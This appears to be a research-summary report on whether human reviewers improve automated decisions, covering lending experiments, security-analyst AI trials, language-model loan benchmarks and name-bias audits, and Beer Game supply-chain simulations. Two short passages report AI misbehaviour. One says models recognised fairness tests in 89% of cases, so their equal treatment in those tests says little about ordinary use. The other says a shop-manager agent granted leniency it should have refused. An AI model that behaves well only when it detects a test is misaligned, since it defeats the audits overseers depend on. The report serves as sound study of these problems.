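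A reviewer can do harm even if she catches most of a system's errors. Suppose she corrects 60% of the wrong decisions she sees but reverses 4% of the correct ones. The table gives the results for 1,000 decisions by each of three systems.

| Wrong before review | Errors she corrects | Errors she adds | Wrong after review |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 30 | 38 | 58 |
| 100 | 60 | 36 | 76 |
| 200 | 120 | 32 | 112 |

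The reviewer makes the best system worse because it gets 950 decisions right and only 50 wrong, which gives her far more chances to add an error than to correct one. If *e* is the system's error rate, *c* the share of errors the reviewer corrects and *w* the share of correct decisions she reverses, review reduces the number of errors only when *ec* > (1 − *e*)*w*. This reviewer therefore reduces errors only when the system is wrong more than 6.25% of the time. The formula counts all errors equally, so review could still be worthwhile if the errors she corrects are more harmful than those she adds.

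### Car loans with and without an underwriter

In 2013 one of the ten largest American car lenders introduced a system that makes lending decisions in place of its underwriters. It kept the underwriters and randomly assigned each application to a person or the machine with equal probability. In *Rise of the Machines*, Jansen, Nguyen and Shams (2021) studied about 2 million of these applications from 4,000 dealerships, which led to about 140,000 loans.

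Random assignment separates the effect of automation from differences between applicants. With so many applications, the two groups should have had almost the same mix of incomes, debts, credit histories and unrecorded traits.

The machine's loans earned a profit of about 29.1%, compared with 26.4% for the underwriters' loans, a relative gain of 10.2%. Its borrowers were 1.6 percentage points less likely to default. They also paid interest rates about 0.44 points higher, which would add roughly $66 to the first year's interest on a $15,000 loan. Some of the lender's gain therefore probably came from borrowers paying more interest.

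The machine and the underwriters handled similar applications on average, but their loans differed because they approved different people on different terms. After Jansen and colleagues adjusted for credit score, loan size, type of car and other factors, the machine's advantage was still 2.4 points. Like any lender's repayment records, the results do not show which side wrongly refused more applicants.

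Part of the underwriters' disadvantage may have come from their incentives. The lender had restrictions on lending high-risk borrowers more than 125% of the car's value, or $12,500 on a $10,000 car. Lenders compete for each loan, so an underwriter who wanted to win business had a reason to offer risky borrowers good terms just below that threshold. The underwriters' loans just below it did go to riskier borrowers at lower interest rates. After three years, the machine's loans in that range had a default rate 8 percentage points lower than the underwriters' loans.

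Lenders often automate simple cases and send difficult ones to people, but this experiment gives some reason to doubt that practice. According to the published version of *Rise of the Machines*, underwriters did about as well as the machine on low-risk, simple loans but worse on riskier, more complex ones. A loan counted as complex if its default was hard to predict from the data. A file with a missing payslip is difficult in a different way, because a person could find information that the machine never had. The underwriters also worked from simplified guidelines for pricing each risk, which may have hurt their performance on complex loans.

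The underwriters in the experiment made their own decisions instead of reviewing the machine's, so it did not test sign-off. Khoei points out that many lenders still rely mainly on people despite results like these. One possible reason is that a model trained on data from past borrowers may make worse predictions about new ones after a sudden economic shock, when an underwriter could adapt.

### Automation and race in pandemic lending

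Leaving decisions to employees can also disadvantage particular groups. Howell, Kuchler and colleagues (2024), in *Lender Automation and Racial Disparities in Credit Access*, studied the Paycheck Protection Program, through which private lenders issued emergency loans to small American firms in 2020 and 2021. Fintech lenders, mostly online firms with highly automated processes, made 17.4% of the loans in the sample but 53.6% of the loans to Black-owned firms.

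Differences between applicants might explain that gap. For example, Black-owned firms could have been riskier or more likely to apply online. Risk is an unlikely explanation, because the government guaranteed every loan in full, so lenders had no financial reason to prefer safer borrowers. The programme also set the interest rate at 1% and the amount at 2.5 times a firm's monthly payroll, so lenders could not charge anyone more.

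To isolate the effect of automation from other differences between lenders, Howell and colleagues studied smaller banks that handed their loan processing to a software provider partway through the programme. They compared the change in these banks' lending with the change at similar banks that did not automate, which removes trends common to both. Automation raised the share of loans that went to Black-owned firms by 6 percentage points, from 4.4% beforehand. The effect was 4.3 points after adjusting for firm size, location and other factors.

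They also used about 280,000 applications from the online marketplace Lendio, which distributed them among lenders almost at random and gave applicants no control over where theirs went. Black-owned firms were as likely as others to get the loan at fintech lenders, but 3.9 percentage points less likely at conventional lenders. Black-owned firms whose applications went to a conventional lender were also 5.8 points more likely to get no loan from any lender.

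Automation helped partly because it made small loans cheaper to process and let banks lend far from their branches. It also gave employees fewer choices about whose application to handle first when some lenders received 100 or 1,000 times their usual number of applications. Automation had a larger effect in places with more anti-Black prejudice, which Howell and colleagues assessed using measures including racist Google searches and bias tests. This suggests that employees' bias was part of the problem.

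The result may not carry over to ordinary lending. Automation in this programme meant checking payroll and other documents, whereas a scoring model that predicts default can itself treat groups unequally. The researchers also had to infer most owners' race from names and locations, although they found similar results among owners who had stated their race. One author works for Ocrolus, which analyses financial documents for lenders and supplied some of the data, and another is an unpaid contractor there.

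### When merchants overruled a stocking system

George Mason University's *In an Algorithmic Workplace, How Can Humans Excel?* (2021) describes a test of human overrides at an American car parts retailer. A statistical tool flagged slow-selling products for removal from particular stores. The retailer's merchants, who decide what its stores stock, rejected more than half of these recommendations. Business professors Saravanan Kesavan and Tarun Kushwaha arranged for the company to apply the merchants' overrides in some stores and ignore them in a random selection of others. The 12-month trial covered more than 30,000 products.

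Human overrides raised profit by more than 23% for products new to the market, but most of the products were older, so stores that followed the overrides were 5.77% less profitable overall.

The merchants probably did better on new products because they had information the tool lacked. A new part has no sales history. While a car is under warranty, its dealer replaces broken parts and buys them from the manufacturer, so the manufacturer knows early which parts are selling. The merchants talked to these suppliers regularly and could ask them which new parts were in demand.

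*Profit Implications of Judgmental Adjustments to Forecast Inputs* (Kesavan, Kushwaha and Steele, 2025) tested a different division of labour in a later experiment at a spare-parts chain. Merchants could change the demand forecast, which an algorithm then used to make the stocking decision. Profit was 4.92% higher on average than with full automation. Unlike in the earlier experiment, merchants did not veto the final decision, but the two experiments may have differed in other ways that also affected profit.

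The experiment covered 24 merchants and 17,476 products. According to Kesavan and colleagues, the fifth of products with the highest gross margins accounted for about 97% of the total gain from the merchants' forecast adjustments. Adjustments reduced profit on some low-margin products. The merchants adjusted the forecasts of about 80% of established products, so they could have skipped many of those adjustments and lost little of the gain.

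A merchant can know something useful and still make a forecast worse. Suppose the algorithm's forecast is 10 units too high. If she cuts it by 8, the error falls to 2. If she cuts it by 25, the forecast is 15 units too low, although she was right about the direction. Kesavan and colleagues express this for many products at once:

variance of the adjusted forecast's error = σ²<sub>ε</sub> + σ²<sub>η</sub> + 2 cov(ε, η)

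Here ε is the algorithm's error, η is the merchant's adjustment, and σ² is the variance, or spread, of each. The covariance cov(ε, η) is negative when merchants tend to lower forecasts that are too high and raise those that are too low. Their adjustments reduce the variance of the errors only if the covariance is below −½σ²<sub>η</sub>. In the experiment, the adjustments added a variance of about 2,361, and the covariance was about −2,065. Twice the covariance is −4,130, so the merchants reduced the variance of the errors by about 1,770.

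Evidence from other firms' records is also mixed. In *Forecast value added in demand planning*, Fildes, Goodwin and De Baets analysed around 147,000 forecasts from six earlier studies. Human adjustments typically improved accuracy for just over half of products. Upward adjustments were more likely to reduce accuracy, while large downward ones typically improved it. Planners may raise a forecast because they hope for a sale or fear running out of stock, but such motives are hard to identify from the forecasts alone.

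### Whether overseers correct a discriminatory system

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a system's output without checking it enough. An underwriter with this bias would approve the refusal in the missed payslip case without opening the payslips. Researchers use the term algorithm aversion for the opposite mistake, rejecting good advice because it comes from a machine.

EU law relies on human oversight to limit discrimination by some AI systems. The Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's science service, studied whether overseers prevent it. In *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues first asked 528 members of the public to act as applicants. These participants did a timed addition task, which stood in for job performance, and decided how much of an investment's proceeds to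 return to a lender.

The researchers used the results to train models that recommended whom to hire or lend to. A "generic" version took gender and nationality into account and strongly favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans. A "fair" version left both out. Then 1,411 banking and human resources professionals in Germany and Italy each chose between applicants in 12 pairs. About a third had the fair version's advice, a third the generic version's and a third none. The researchers warned users of the generic version that relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

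The warning did not make them more sceptical. Gaudeul and colleagues report that the professionals followed the advice in 55% of cases, whether or not it was biased. Choosing at random would have matched it in 50%. Even this weak influence changed the outcomes. Without AI, the professionals favoured women and Germans. With the fair system, they still favoured Germans but no longer favoured women. With the generic system, they discriminated against women and Italians.

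Gaudeul and colleagues interpret the low rate of agreement as algorithm aversion. Most participants would have earned more by always following the advice, but they often preferred their own judgement. Their reasons for departing from the advice had little to do with fairness, so their disagreement was poorly suited to correcting the system's bias. Their own preferences among applicants affected their choices as much with AI as without it.

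The experiment also paid participants based on how well the applicants they chose performed, rather than on fairness, and following the biased system's advice was financially worthwhile. In later interviews, participants said they would put their employer's interests above their own view of fairness if the two conflicted. A bank creates a similar conflict when it pays reviewers based on loan performance but expects them to correct discrimination.

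The experiment differed from a working bank in several ways. Participants earned only about €4 to €6 on average, and no one's job or loan depended on their choices. They picked one of two strangers, whereas an underwriter usually approves or rejects one application. The models were random forests, which combine many decision trees, so the results may not hold for a language model that writes a persuasive explanation.

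Comparable research on other systems is rare. Kaya and Bogers (2026), who study recruitment, note that few studies have compared the fairness of decisions by people, by AI and by people using AI.

### Security analysts working with AI

Some of the few controlled tests of newer AI tools have involved security teams, but companies that sell such tools paid for or supported the main tests. In *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent*, Bono (2025) tested an AI agent that sorts emails employees have reported as suspicious. Microsoft makes the agent and employs Bono. Analysts who used the agent found up to 6.5 times as many malicious emails per minute of work as a control group without it, and the accuracy of their verdicts improved by 77%.

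If that 77% is a relative increase in the share of correct verdicts, the analysts without the agent were right at most 56% of the time, since a higher share would put the group with the agent above 100%. The task must then have been very hard without the agent. Part of the gain in speed came from the agent's ordering of the queue, because an analyst who opens the likely attacks first will find more of them in an hour, even if she judges each email no better than before.

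Bono also found that analysts did not tend to rubber-stamp the agent's malicious verdicts, and that they spent 53% more time on malicious emails. This is some evidence against automation bias. But wrongly accepting a verdict that an email is harmless is more dangerous, because it may let in an attacker, while wrongly accepting a malicious verdict mainly inconveniences a colleague. Accepting a harmless verdict is also more tempting, because it clears the case from the queue.

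The Cloud Security Alliance (2025) ran a similar comparison with Dropzone AI, which sells AI for security operations centers. Analysts using AI completed investigations 45% to 61% faster and were 22% to 29% more accurate than those working manually. IT Brief New Zealand reports that the study randomly assigned 148 participants and scored their work on simulated cases against experts' model answers. The alliance did the analysis and said that Dropzone AI did not influence the findings.

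Both trials measured how much AI helped the analysts. Researchers would have to compare the team of analyst and AI with the AI working alone on the same cases to measure what the analysts contributed. If the AI alone were right in 95% of cases and the team in 93%, the analysts would have made the AI's decisions less accurate, even though the AI had helped them.

Observational studies can follow analysts in their everyday work, though without a control group. *It is Not Yet Another Tool* (2026) describes an agent that gathers evidence and drafts reports in a working security operations center, while analysts make the final decision. Two researchers embedded in the team used it first, and experienced analysts then had access to it for four months. The analysts could choose whether to use it, so those who did may have liked it more, or used it on different alerts, than a randomly chosen group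 would have.

Reviewers' habits can change as they gain experience with a system. Mohsin and colleagues describe analysts who at first verified every suggestion from an assistant called CyberAlly. As it proved accurate, they began to step in only when they thought it necessary. This could be a sensible response to a reliable tool or the beginning of automation bias. Managers could find out which by planting a few wrong suggestions and counting how many the analysts caught.

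*Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment for SOC Alert Triage* (2026) notes that little research has tested whether the way a system presents its confidence changes analysts' decisions, especially when one kind of mistake does much more harm than another, as is usual in a security operations center (SOC).

### When review works

The main reply to these disappointing results is that reviewers often work under bad conditions, and that people can correct a system when they have time, their own information and few enough cases to examine each one properly. An article in The Parliament Magazine by researchers on human oversight cites British child welfare experts who corrected a system's wrong advice. But the same researchers also ran an experiment in which people did not learn to disregard poor recommendations, even after several rounds and an explanation of how the algorithm worked.

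There is fairly strong evidence that reviewers help more when they have information the system lacks. The merchants helped most with new car parts, for which their suppliers could give them details missing from the data. A loan officer who can phone an employer to confirm a salary also has an independent source, but one who sees only the income figure the language model extracted cannot notice the second payslip.

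Reviewers also need to check the system's output with little effort. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) draws on earlier research to distinguish two kinds of error caused by automation bias. In an error of commission, a person follows wrong advice, as when an analyst disables an innocent employee's account because the agent flagged the login as malicious. In an error of omission, a person misses a problem that the system did not flag, such as a forwarding rule in the mailbox. Explanations can make people rely on a system too much, but they help when checking the answer is easier than doing the whole task. A lender could therefore show the payslips beside the extracted income instead of a paragraph on why the figure is reliable.

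In the same research, people relied less blindly on AI when they decided before seeing its recommendation. An analyst could record her own verdict on a login and then compare it with the agent's. This protects her from anchoring on a wrong answer, but it takes about as long as working without the agent, so it suits a sample of cases or a few high-stakes ones better than thousands of routine alerts.

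Fewer studies have directly tested the effects of time and caseload. An analyst who needs 20 minutes per investigation can handle 24 alerts in an eight-hour shift. If she has to sign off 480, she has one minute for each and can do little more than read the agent's summary. Such pressure can cause problems, as it did with the pandemic loans, when employees who could not process every application had to choose whose to take first.

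Reviewers may also need better guidance and feedback. In interviews, the professionals in the Joint Research Centre's experiment wanted clearer guidance on when to override a system and feedback on whether their decisions turned out well. An underwriter who never learns which of her overrides were mistakes has little chance to improve. The EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025) recommends giving reviewers data on their own performance and possible biases, and monitoring outcomes continuously.

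A company could have a second language model do the review to avoid human weaknesses, but a model may also rely too heavily on its sources. In Anthropic's shop, the manager agent approved most of the requests for leniency that it should have refused. *Trusting the Tool* tests whether language models that look for security flaws in code rely too much on a scanning program's reports that the code is safe. It also tests whether making the models commit to an answer before they see those reports, which helps people, helps them too.

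## Tests of language models on loan files

Lenders publish little about their mistakes, so researchers write their own loan files and test language models on them. In some tests, they know the right answer because they wrote the file. In others, they submit one application under several names and compare the decisions. No underwriter corrects the models, no real loan depends on the result, and none of these tests covers a system that a lender runs.

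### Questions about mortgage files

*MortarBench* (Toles, Lu and colleagues, 2026) tests seven language models on questions that American mortgage officers ask about applicants. Each applicant's file contains 60 days of bank transactions and a standard form listing the borrower's jobs, assets and debts. One question is whether the payroll deposits match the employers on the form, a check that could have exposed the missed payslip.

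Because real statements are private, the researchers generated artificial ones. They used 300 real applicants' statements only for summary figures, such as how often people received wages or paid bank fees and how large those payments were. They then created new transactions that followed the same pattern, labelled each one by type, and filled in the form to match.

A program then edits the file so that the question has a known answer. Suppose the question is how many "buy now, pay later" payments the applicant made, and the researchers want the answer to be three. If the statement contains five, the program deletes two. It also corrects the total debts on the form if they no longer match. The researchers did this for 47 questions, adapted from ones that users had asked a working loan-assistant chatbot, with four files per question, for a total of 188 cases.

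Most questions ask for a list of transactions, so an answer can be partly right. The researchers scored answers with a measure called F1:

F1 = 2 × correct items / (2 × correct items + wrongly included items + missed items)

If four deposits belong on the list and the model returns those four plus two others, its F1 is 8 / (8 + 2), or 80%. A yes-or-no answer scores either 100% or 0%.

Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro had the highest average F1, at 80.8%, just ahead of DeepSeek V4 Pro and GPT-5.5. It got 97% of the yes-or-no questions right but averaged only 72.2% on lists of transactions. In 36.7% of the list questions, it included at least one transaction that didn't belong, but it never omitted a correct one. Depending on the question, an extra transaction could overstate the applicant's debts or income and lead to a wrong refusal or a wrong approval.

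The researchers had the model rate its confidence in each transaction from 1 to 5 and kept only those rated 5. This filter removed some of the extra items and raised Gemini's F1 to 83.6%, although Gemini now missed a transaction in 3.3% of the list questions. The filter helped six of the seven models and made DeepSeek worse. The researchers chose the cut-off of 5 by trying several values on Gemini, so Gemini's improvement might be smaller on new files.

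MortarBench tests how well models answer questions about loan files. It doesn't test whether they approve the right loans, and a lender could still make the right decision after a small misreading. The researchers also aimed to cover unusual cases, so models may make fewer errors on ordinary files. Four of the nine authors work for Tidalwave, a mortgage-software firm that helped fund the study.

### Errors that recur

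A lender that asks a model several times and takes the most common answer will remove errors only if they are occasional slips. Toles and colleagues looked for a pattern in the errors by comparing pairs of files they had built for the same question and the same answer. Gemini was wrong on one file 76.0% of the time when it was wrong on the other, and 7.1% of the time when it was right on the other. The ratio of these figures is 10.7, and it would be 1 if errors were random. The other models had ratios between 3.0 and 6.8.

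Toles and colleagues conclude that the great majority of errors come from stable false beliefs, such as the belief that every wire transfer comes from abroad. The ratio alone can't establish this, because differences in difficulty between questions can also produce a high ratio. A model that always answered 70% of the questions correctly and guessed on the other 30%, with a 75% chance of being wrong on each guess, would have an overall error rate of 22.5%, close to Gemini's 22.9%. It would repeat an error 75% of the time and make an error after a correct answer about 7% of the time, which gives a ratio of about 10 without any stable belief.

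The researchers read through 36 wrong list answers by Gemini, which provide better evidence. In a third of them, the model had mistaken one type of transaction for another, such as a personal loan for a "buy now, pay later" payment. In ten, it had failed to compare amounts properly, for example by accepting rent payments that exceeded the total on the form. Another eight showed a lack of knowledge about mortgages. Giving the models the lending guide of Fannie Mae, which buys American mortgages from lenders, did not improve their accuracy. The guide mostly covers procedure, but the models needed help with cases such as whether a monthly payment to a roommate counts as rent.

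Asking the model several times and taking the majority answer would probably not help, whether the model is guessing or consistently makes the same error, because a model that is wrong three times out of four will usually be wrong in the majority too. The lender could instead send a file to a person whenever the answers disagree. That may catch a model that is guessing, but not one that gives the same wrong answer every time. Submitting an identical file repeatedly would show which problem a lender has.

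### Deposits from people with non-English names

Toles and colleagues also added deposits to the statements, varying only the sender's name, and asked the models which deposits could be of foreign origin. Overall, the seven models flagged 15.7% of deposits from people with English names as possibly foreign, compared with 74.0% of those from people with non-English names. Gemini, DeepSeek and GPT-5.5 never flagged a deposit from a person with an English name.

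The script in which the names were written explains part of this difference. The models labelled 92.4% of deposits as foreign when the name appeared in Arabic, Hindi or Chinese script, which is unusual on an American bank statement and could itself be a clue. When the researchers wrote the same names in Latin letters, the figure was still 52.9%, compared with 46.4% for Spanish and French names. The researchers asked which deposits *could* be foreign, which encourages a long list, but deposits under English names could also come from abroad.

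The confidence filter narrowed the gap from 58.3 to 33.1 percentage points on average. The researchers did not test how the answers would affect a lending decision. If a lender demanded proof of where each foreign deposit came from, an applicant whose roommate has a Chinese name would have to document the roommate's share of the rent, but one whose roommate is called Smith would not.

### Changing only the applicant's name

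Labour economists were the first to use names to test for discrimination. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026) recounts how employers called back more applicants with White-sounding names than with Black-sounding names, even though their résumés were identical. Researchers now test language models in the same way, by sending them matched applications.

Morla, Bellibatlu and colleagues (2026), in *AgentFairBench*, wrote 12 loan applications and submitted each under six kinds of name (White, Black and Hispanic, each male and female). The model decides each version in a separate call, without access to the others. It returns an approval or refusal and an interest tier from 1 (cheapest) to 5. The benchmark includes the tier because a lender could approve every group equally often and still charge one of them more.

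The benchmark tests models under conditions meant to resemble increasingly capable agents, but each condition is a single call to the model. In one, the model is prompted to reason step by step. In another, it plays both an advocate and a sceptic. In a third, it can request more information, but it receives none and decides anyway. The results therefore provide little evidence about an agent that opens documents and runs searches over many steps.

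### Why six groups always look unequal

A model can give different answers to the same loan application submitted twice. To show that applicants' names affect the answers, a researcher has to find larger differences between names than between repeats. An early draft of AgentFairBench made this comparison wrongly, by comparing the gap between the highest and lowest of six groups with the difference between two repeated calls. The gap was about 2.4 times as large, and Morla and colleagues took that as evidence of substantial disparity.

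Six random results are more likely to differ than two. Suppose a model approves a borderline application half the time, whatever the name. Two calls with the same name will disagree 50% of the time. Six calls, one for each group, will include a disagreement about 97% of the time, because they agree only if all six are approvals or all six are refusals. Comparing these two rates would suggest that the model discriminates, even though it ignores names.

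For scores that vary in a bell-shaped pattern with standard deviation σ, the average gap between two calls is 1.128σ, and the average spread across six is 2.534σ. The spurious factor is therefore:

2.534σ / 1.128σ ≈ 2.25

This artefact accounted for nearly all of the 2.4 in the draft. It grows with the number of groups, from a factor of 1.5 for three groups to 2.73 for ten. Morla and colleagues corrected the comparison by measuring the spread that six repeated calls would produce.

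### Results for loan applications

After the correction, Morla and colleagues found no consistent effect of names on lending. They tested Anthropic's Haiku and Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from Meta that anyone can download. In all five conditions, Haiku's interest tiers varied less between groups than would be expected from six repeated calls. Llama had one unusually wide spread between groups, 2.4 times what repetition would produce, but no group did consistently worse across the 12 applications.

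The test could easily have missed a moderate effect. For Haiku, the test had a 92% chance of detecting a shift against one group of 0.8 standard deviations of the model's call-to-call variation, but only a 48% chance of detecting a shift of 0.5. For Llama, which had fewer repeated calls, the chances were 77% and 33%.

Haiku's decisions also left little room for an applicant's name to affect the outcome, because it approved 93.8% of the borderline applications. It approved 35.7% of those that the researchers had designed as clear refusals, which would make it a poor underwriter even though it treated the groups about equally. A lending practitioner who reviewed the applications agreed with 92% of the researchers' labels, so poor labelling explains few of these approvals.

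Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, reused the 12 applications with newer models, including GPT-5.6 Terra, Claude Sonnet 5 and Kimi K3. Five models rated applications from 1 to 5, approved or refused them, and ranked them in groups of four. Across lending, hiring and medical triage, they made 36 comparisons between White names and those of other groups. About two would look significant by chance alone, and none remained significant after the researchers allowed for this. For the loan rankings, however, the test was too imprecise to exclude a small penalty.

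An application's position in the list had an effect at least comparable to that of any group of names. The first application listed gained about 0.11 places in the ranking. This could matter if a model chose whose file to process first, as bank employees did during the pandemic, but it would not affect a lender that decides each application separately.

Vohra and Ravikiran also found that models can recognise a fairness test. The models ranked four identical applications under different names as equal every time. When asked the purpose of the request, they called it a fairness or bias test in 89% of cases. Equal rankings in such an obvious test are weak evidence of how a model treats applicants it sees one at a time.

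Hiring tests have found small effects, sometimes in an unexpected direction. Morla and colleagues found that names reliably affected scores in four combinations of model and condition, and White men's names scored lowest in all four, by 1.4 to 2.7 points out of 100. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (2026), an audit of 14 models, found gaps of 0.4 to 3.0 percentage points in favour of Black-sounding names, though one model favoured White-sounding names. Earlier work described in the pain-management paper found that models gave the least favourable advice to people with Black women's names. A lender therefore can't predict from these results which group a new model would disadvantage, or assume that hiring results apply to loans.

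### Group differences inside a model

A model can treat two groups equally in its decisions and still contain information that distinguishes them. In the preliminary paper *Fair outputs, Biased Internals*, Tripathy and Buckmann (2026), two Bank of England employees writing in their own names, looked for such information in Google's Gemma 3. They wrote 1,500 pairs of mortgage applications. Both applications in a pair had the same income, credit score, loan and county, but one had a typically White name and the other a typically Black name. Gemma approved 27.27% of the applications with White names and 27.13% of those with Black names.

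A language model processes text in layers, each passing a long list of numbers to the next. Tripathy and Buckmann recorded these numbers just before the model gave its decision and calculated the average difference between the two versions of each application. The difference grew through the layers and then almost vanished in the last one. It was small throughout, at about 1% of the numbers' typical size in the two layers where they made that comparison.

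The researchers then added multiples of this difference to the numbers for individual applications, to see whether it could change a decision. When they pushed the middle layers towards the Black average by 40 times the difference, nearly all of 32 approved applications with White names became refusals. Pushing refused applications with Black names towards the White average rarely produced an approval. In another model, Qwen 2.5, the push changed decisions mostly for applications with Black names. In a third, Llama 3.1, it made the output incoherent.

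The intervention was far stronger than a change of name. If the natural difference is about 1% of the typical size of the numbers, an intervention 40 times as large is about 40%. Tripathy and Buckmann checked their result with differences between names from the same racial group, which changed far fewer decisions. But those differences were much smaller, so a fairer check would scale them up to the same size. The experiment shows that the model carries a group signal that can affect lending decisions, but not that the signal affected decisions made without the intervention.

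Tripathy and Buckmann also produced large gaps in approvals by altering the instructions or retraining a tiny part of the model. A lender that had already tested its system would need to test it again after either kind of change.

### Committees of agents

Unequal treatment can also occur before the decision. *Beyond Outcome Gaps* (Zhao, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) mainly studied hiring but added a simulation of 24,000 credit applications. Language models played a credit analyst, a risk officer and an advocate for the borrower, and each case went through a further review stage. The researchers kept each applicant's income and requested loan the same but changed details such as identity, university and gaps in income.

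The gap in approval rates between majority and minority applicants ranged from 1.8 percentage points in favour of one group to 3.7 in favour of the other, depending on the model and type of loan. In all four set-ups, the agents requested investigations of minority applicants more often, by 0.01 to 3.18 points. A lender that counted only approvals would miss this difference, and some applicants might give up when asked for more documents.

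The lowest of those figures is nearly zero, and Zhao and colleagues report only raw differences, without testing whether chance could explain them. The agents also only output requests to investigate, and nobody carried out the checks. A layoff in the applicant's history had a larger effect, lowering approvals by 0.6 to 7.9 points. That may be fair, since someone who recently lost a job may have more trouble repaying.

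### Why the results differ

The 58-point gap in MortarBench is compatible with the tiny gaps in approvals because the models had different tasks. A name looks much more relevant when the question is whether money came from abroad than it does beside a credit score and an income. Tripathy and Buckmann gave the model a short list of figures, so it had no bank statements to misread. Approval tests of this kind can miss unequal treatment that starts when a model reads the documents.

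Lenders may also use language models more often to read documents than to predict credit risk. Tripathy and Buckmann note that language models can extract information from text, but usually predict credit risk from tables of figures less well than established scoring models. If a lender uses a language model to read statements and a scoring model to decide, testing only the scoring model would miss the reading step, where Toles and colleagues found the largest gap.

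The choice of cue matters too, because a name can suggest social class or nationality as well as race. When Morla and colleagues asked two models about the names alone, the models judged people with Hispanic names to be foreign-born in 70% and 100% of ratings, compared with at most 10% for people with White or Black names. A difference in how a model treats Hispanic names could therefore reflect assumptions about immigration.

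The statistic can change the conclusion even within one set of results. The published rates from Tripathy and Buckmann's test imply these numbers of paired applications:

| | Approved with Black name | Refused with Black name |
|---|---|---|
| Approved with White name | 397 | 12 |
| Refused with White name | 10 | 1,081 |

The approval rates differ by only two applications in 1,500, or 0.13 percentage points. But changing the name changed the decision in 22 pairs, or about 1.5%. The changes went in both directions and nearly cancelled out, so comparing approval rates misses most of them.

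Priest (2026), in *Same Facts, Different Remedy*, found the same pattern on a larger scale in a related task, deciding what customers should receive after complaining about a financial company. He had language models rewrite each complaint in 36 styles associated with different ages, places, education levels and social positions, and told them to keep every fact. Three AI systems then chose a remedy. The share of complaints that led to an award of money differed by at most half a percentage point between groups, but two versions of the same complaint received different decisions about money 2.6% to 6.3% of the time.

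Some of the rewrites accidentally changed the facts. Two other language models checked a sample, and one flagged important changes in 3.3% of the rewrites and the other in 11.7%. Decisions still varied among the rewrites that neither had flagged. Priest also tried converting every complaint into one plain style before the decision. For one of the systems, GPT-4o-mini, this cut the gap between education levels by 94% but did not make individual decisions more stable.

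## Simulated supply chains run by language-model agents

Large firms publish almost nothing about the mistakes their ordering agents make, so researchers have put language models in charge of simulated supply chains. Bad orders in a simulation harm nobody, and researchers can replay the same weeks with the same customers repeatedly. Most of these studies use the Beer Game, a management exercise about a beer supply chain. In the most detailed study, agents ran the chain at lower cost than the average student team, but their orders varied between identical games.

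### The Beer Game

Jay Forrester developed the beer game at MIT, and teachers have used it since the 1950s, according to *Behaviorally Grounded Model-Based and Model Free Cost Reduction* (2022). A retailer sells beer to customers and buys it from a wholesaler, which buys from a distributor, which buys from a factory. Each week, every player decides only how many cases to order from the next firm up the chain, except the factory, which decides how many to produce.

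In *Reliability and Effectiveness of Autonomous AI Agents in Supply Chain Management* (Long, Simchi-Levi and colleagues, 2026), each firm pays $0.50 a week for every case in stock and $1 a week for every case of backlog, which is beer it owes but cannot yet deliver. An order takes a week to reach the supplier, and the beer arrives two weeks after the supplier ships it. The players all want the lowest total cost for the chain, but only the retailer sees what customers buy, and the standard rules forbid the players to communicate (*A Deep Q-Network for the Beer Game*, 2017).

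Customers usually buy 4 cases a week for the first four weeks and 8 a week after that. Suppose each firm wants to keep one week's stock in reserve, based on the latest order it received. In week 5, the retailer sells 8 cases. It orders 8 to replace them and 4 more to raise its reserve from 4 to 8. A week later, the wholesaler receives this order for 12 and takes it as the new level of demand. It orders 12 to replace what it ships and 8 more to raise its reserve from 4 to 12. When orders fall again, each firm uses up its surplus before it buys more.

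| Week | Customers buy | Retailer orders | Wholesaler orders | Distributor orders | Factory produces |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 5 | 8 | 12 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 6 | 8 | 8 | 20 | 4 | 4 |
| 7 | 8 | 8 | 4 | 36 | 4 |
| 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 | 0 | 68 |
| 9 | 8 | 8 | 8 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 | 0 |

Sales rose by 4 cases a week, yet production jumped from 4 cases to 68 and then stopped. This is the bullwhip effect, in which swings in orders grow as they pass from retailer back to factory. The retailer bought its 4 extra cases only once, but the wholesaler could not tell them from a rise in sales. The example leaves out delivery delays, which tend to make the swings worse. A player who is short of beer often orders more each week and forgets about the cases already on their way.

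Researchers measure the effect by comparing the variance of two neighbouring firms' orders over the weeks of one game. If *q*<sub>k,t</sub> is the order that firm *k* places in week *t*, and firm *k* − 1 is its customer, there is a bullwhip effect when:

Var<sub>t</sub>(*q*<sub>k,t</sub>) / Var<sub>t</sub>(*q*<sub>k−1,t</sub>) > 1

In the table, the variance is 4.6 for the retailer's orders and 27.4 for the wholesaler's, which gives a ratio of 6.

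### Agents against student teams

Long and colleagues gave each of the four roles to a language model. Every week, each agent received its firm's stock, backlog, latest incoming order, last order and last delivery, and replied with the number of cases to order. The simulation then placed the order without anyone's approval. The researchers compared the results with those of 12 teams at Georgia Tech, more than 100 students in total, who had played under the same conditions.

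In the best configuration, which gave the agents a spending limit and information about customer demand, their costs over 20 weeks averaged $652, about 80% below the student average of $3,207. The paper's main text attributes this result to Qwen-3 4B, a small model from Alibaba, but the appendix lists the same figures under an older model, Qwen2.5 3B Instruct, so it is unclear which model produced them.

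A few disastrous games inflate the student average. Five of the 11 teams in the comparison spent less than $1,100, and four spent more than $4,700. The agents' average was 62% below the median team's $1,735 and close to the best team's $695.50. The student average would have been even higher if the researchers had not left out a twelfth team, whose costs reached $208,920.

Newer models did much better than older ones. Without any help, OpenAI's GPT-4o mini ran up costs of $7,093 over 20 weeks, more than twice the student average, while its successor, GPT-5 mini, ran up $2,142. Two other models, Microsoft's Phi-4 and DeepSeek-R1-0528, broke basic ordering rules in more than a quarter of cases.

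To test reliability, the researchers ran a longer, 25-week game 30 times with each of three models. GPT-5 mini's costs averaged $3,927 per run, with a worst run of $8,644. Qwen-3 4B averaged $1,585, with a worst run of $2,847, and Meta's Llama 4 Maverick averaged $4,026, with a worst run of $8,912.

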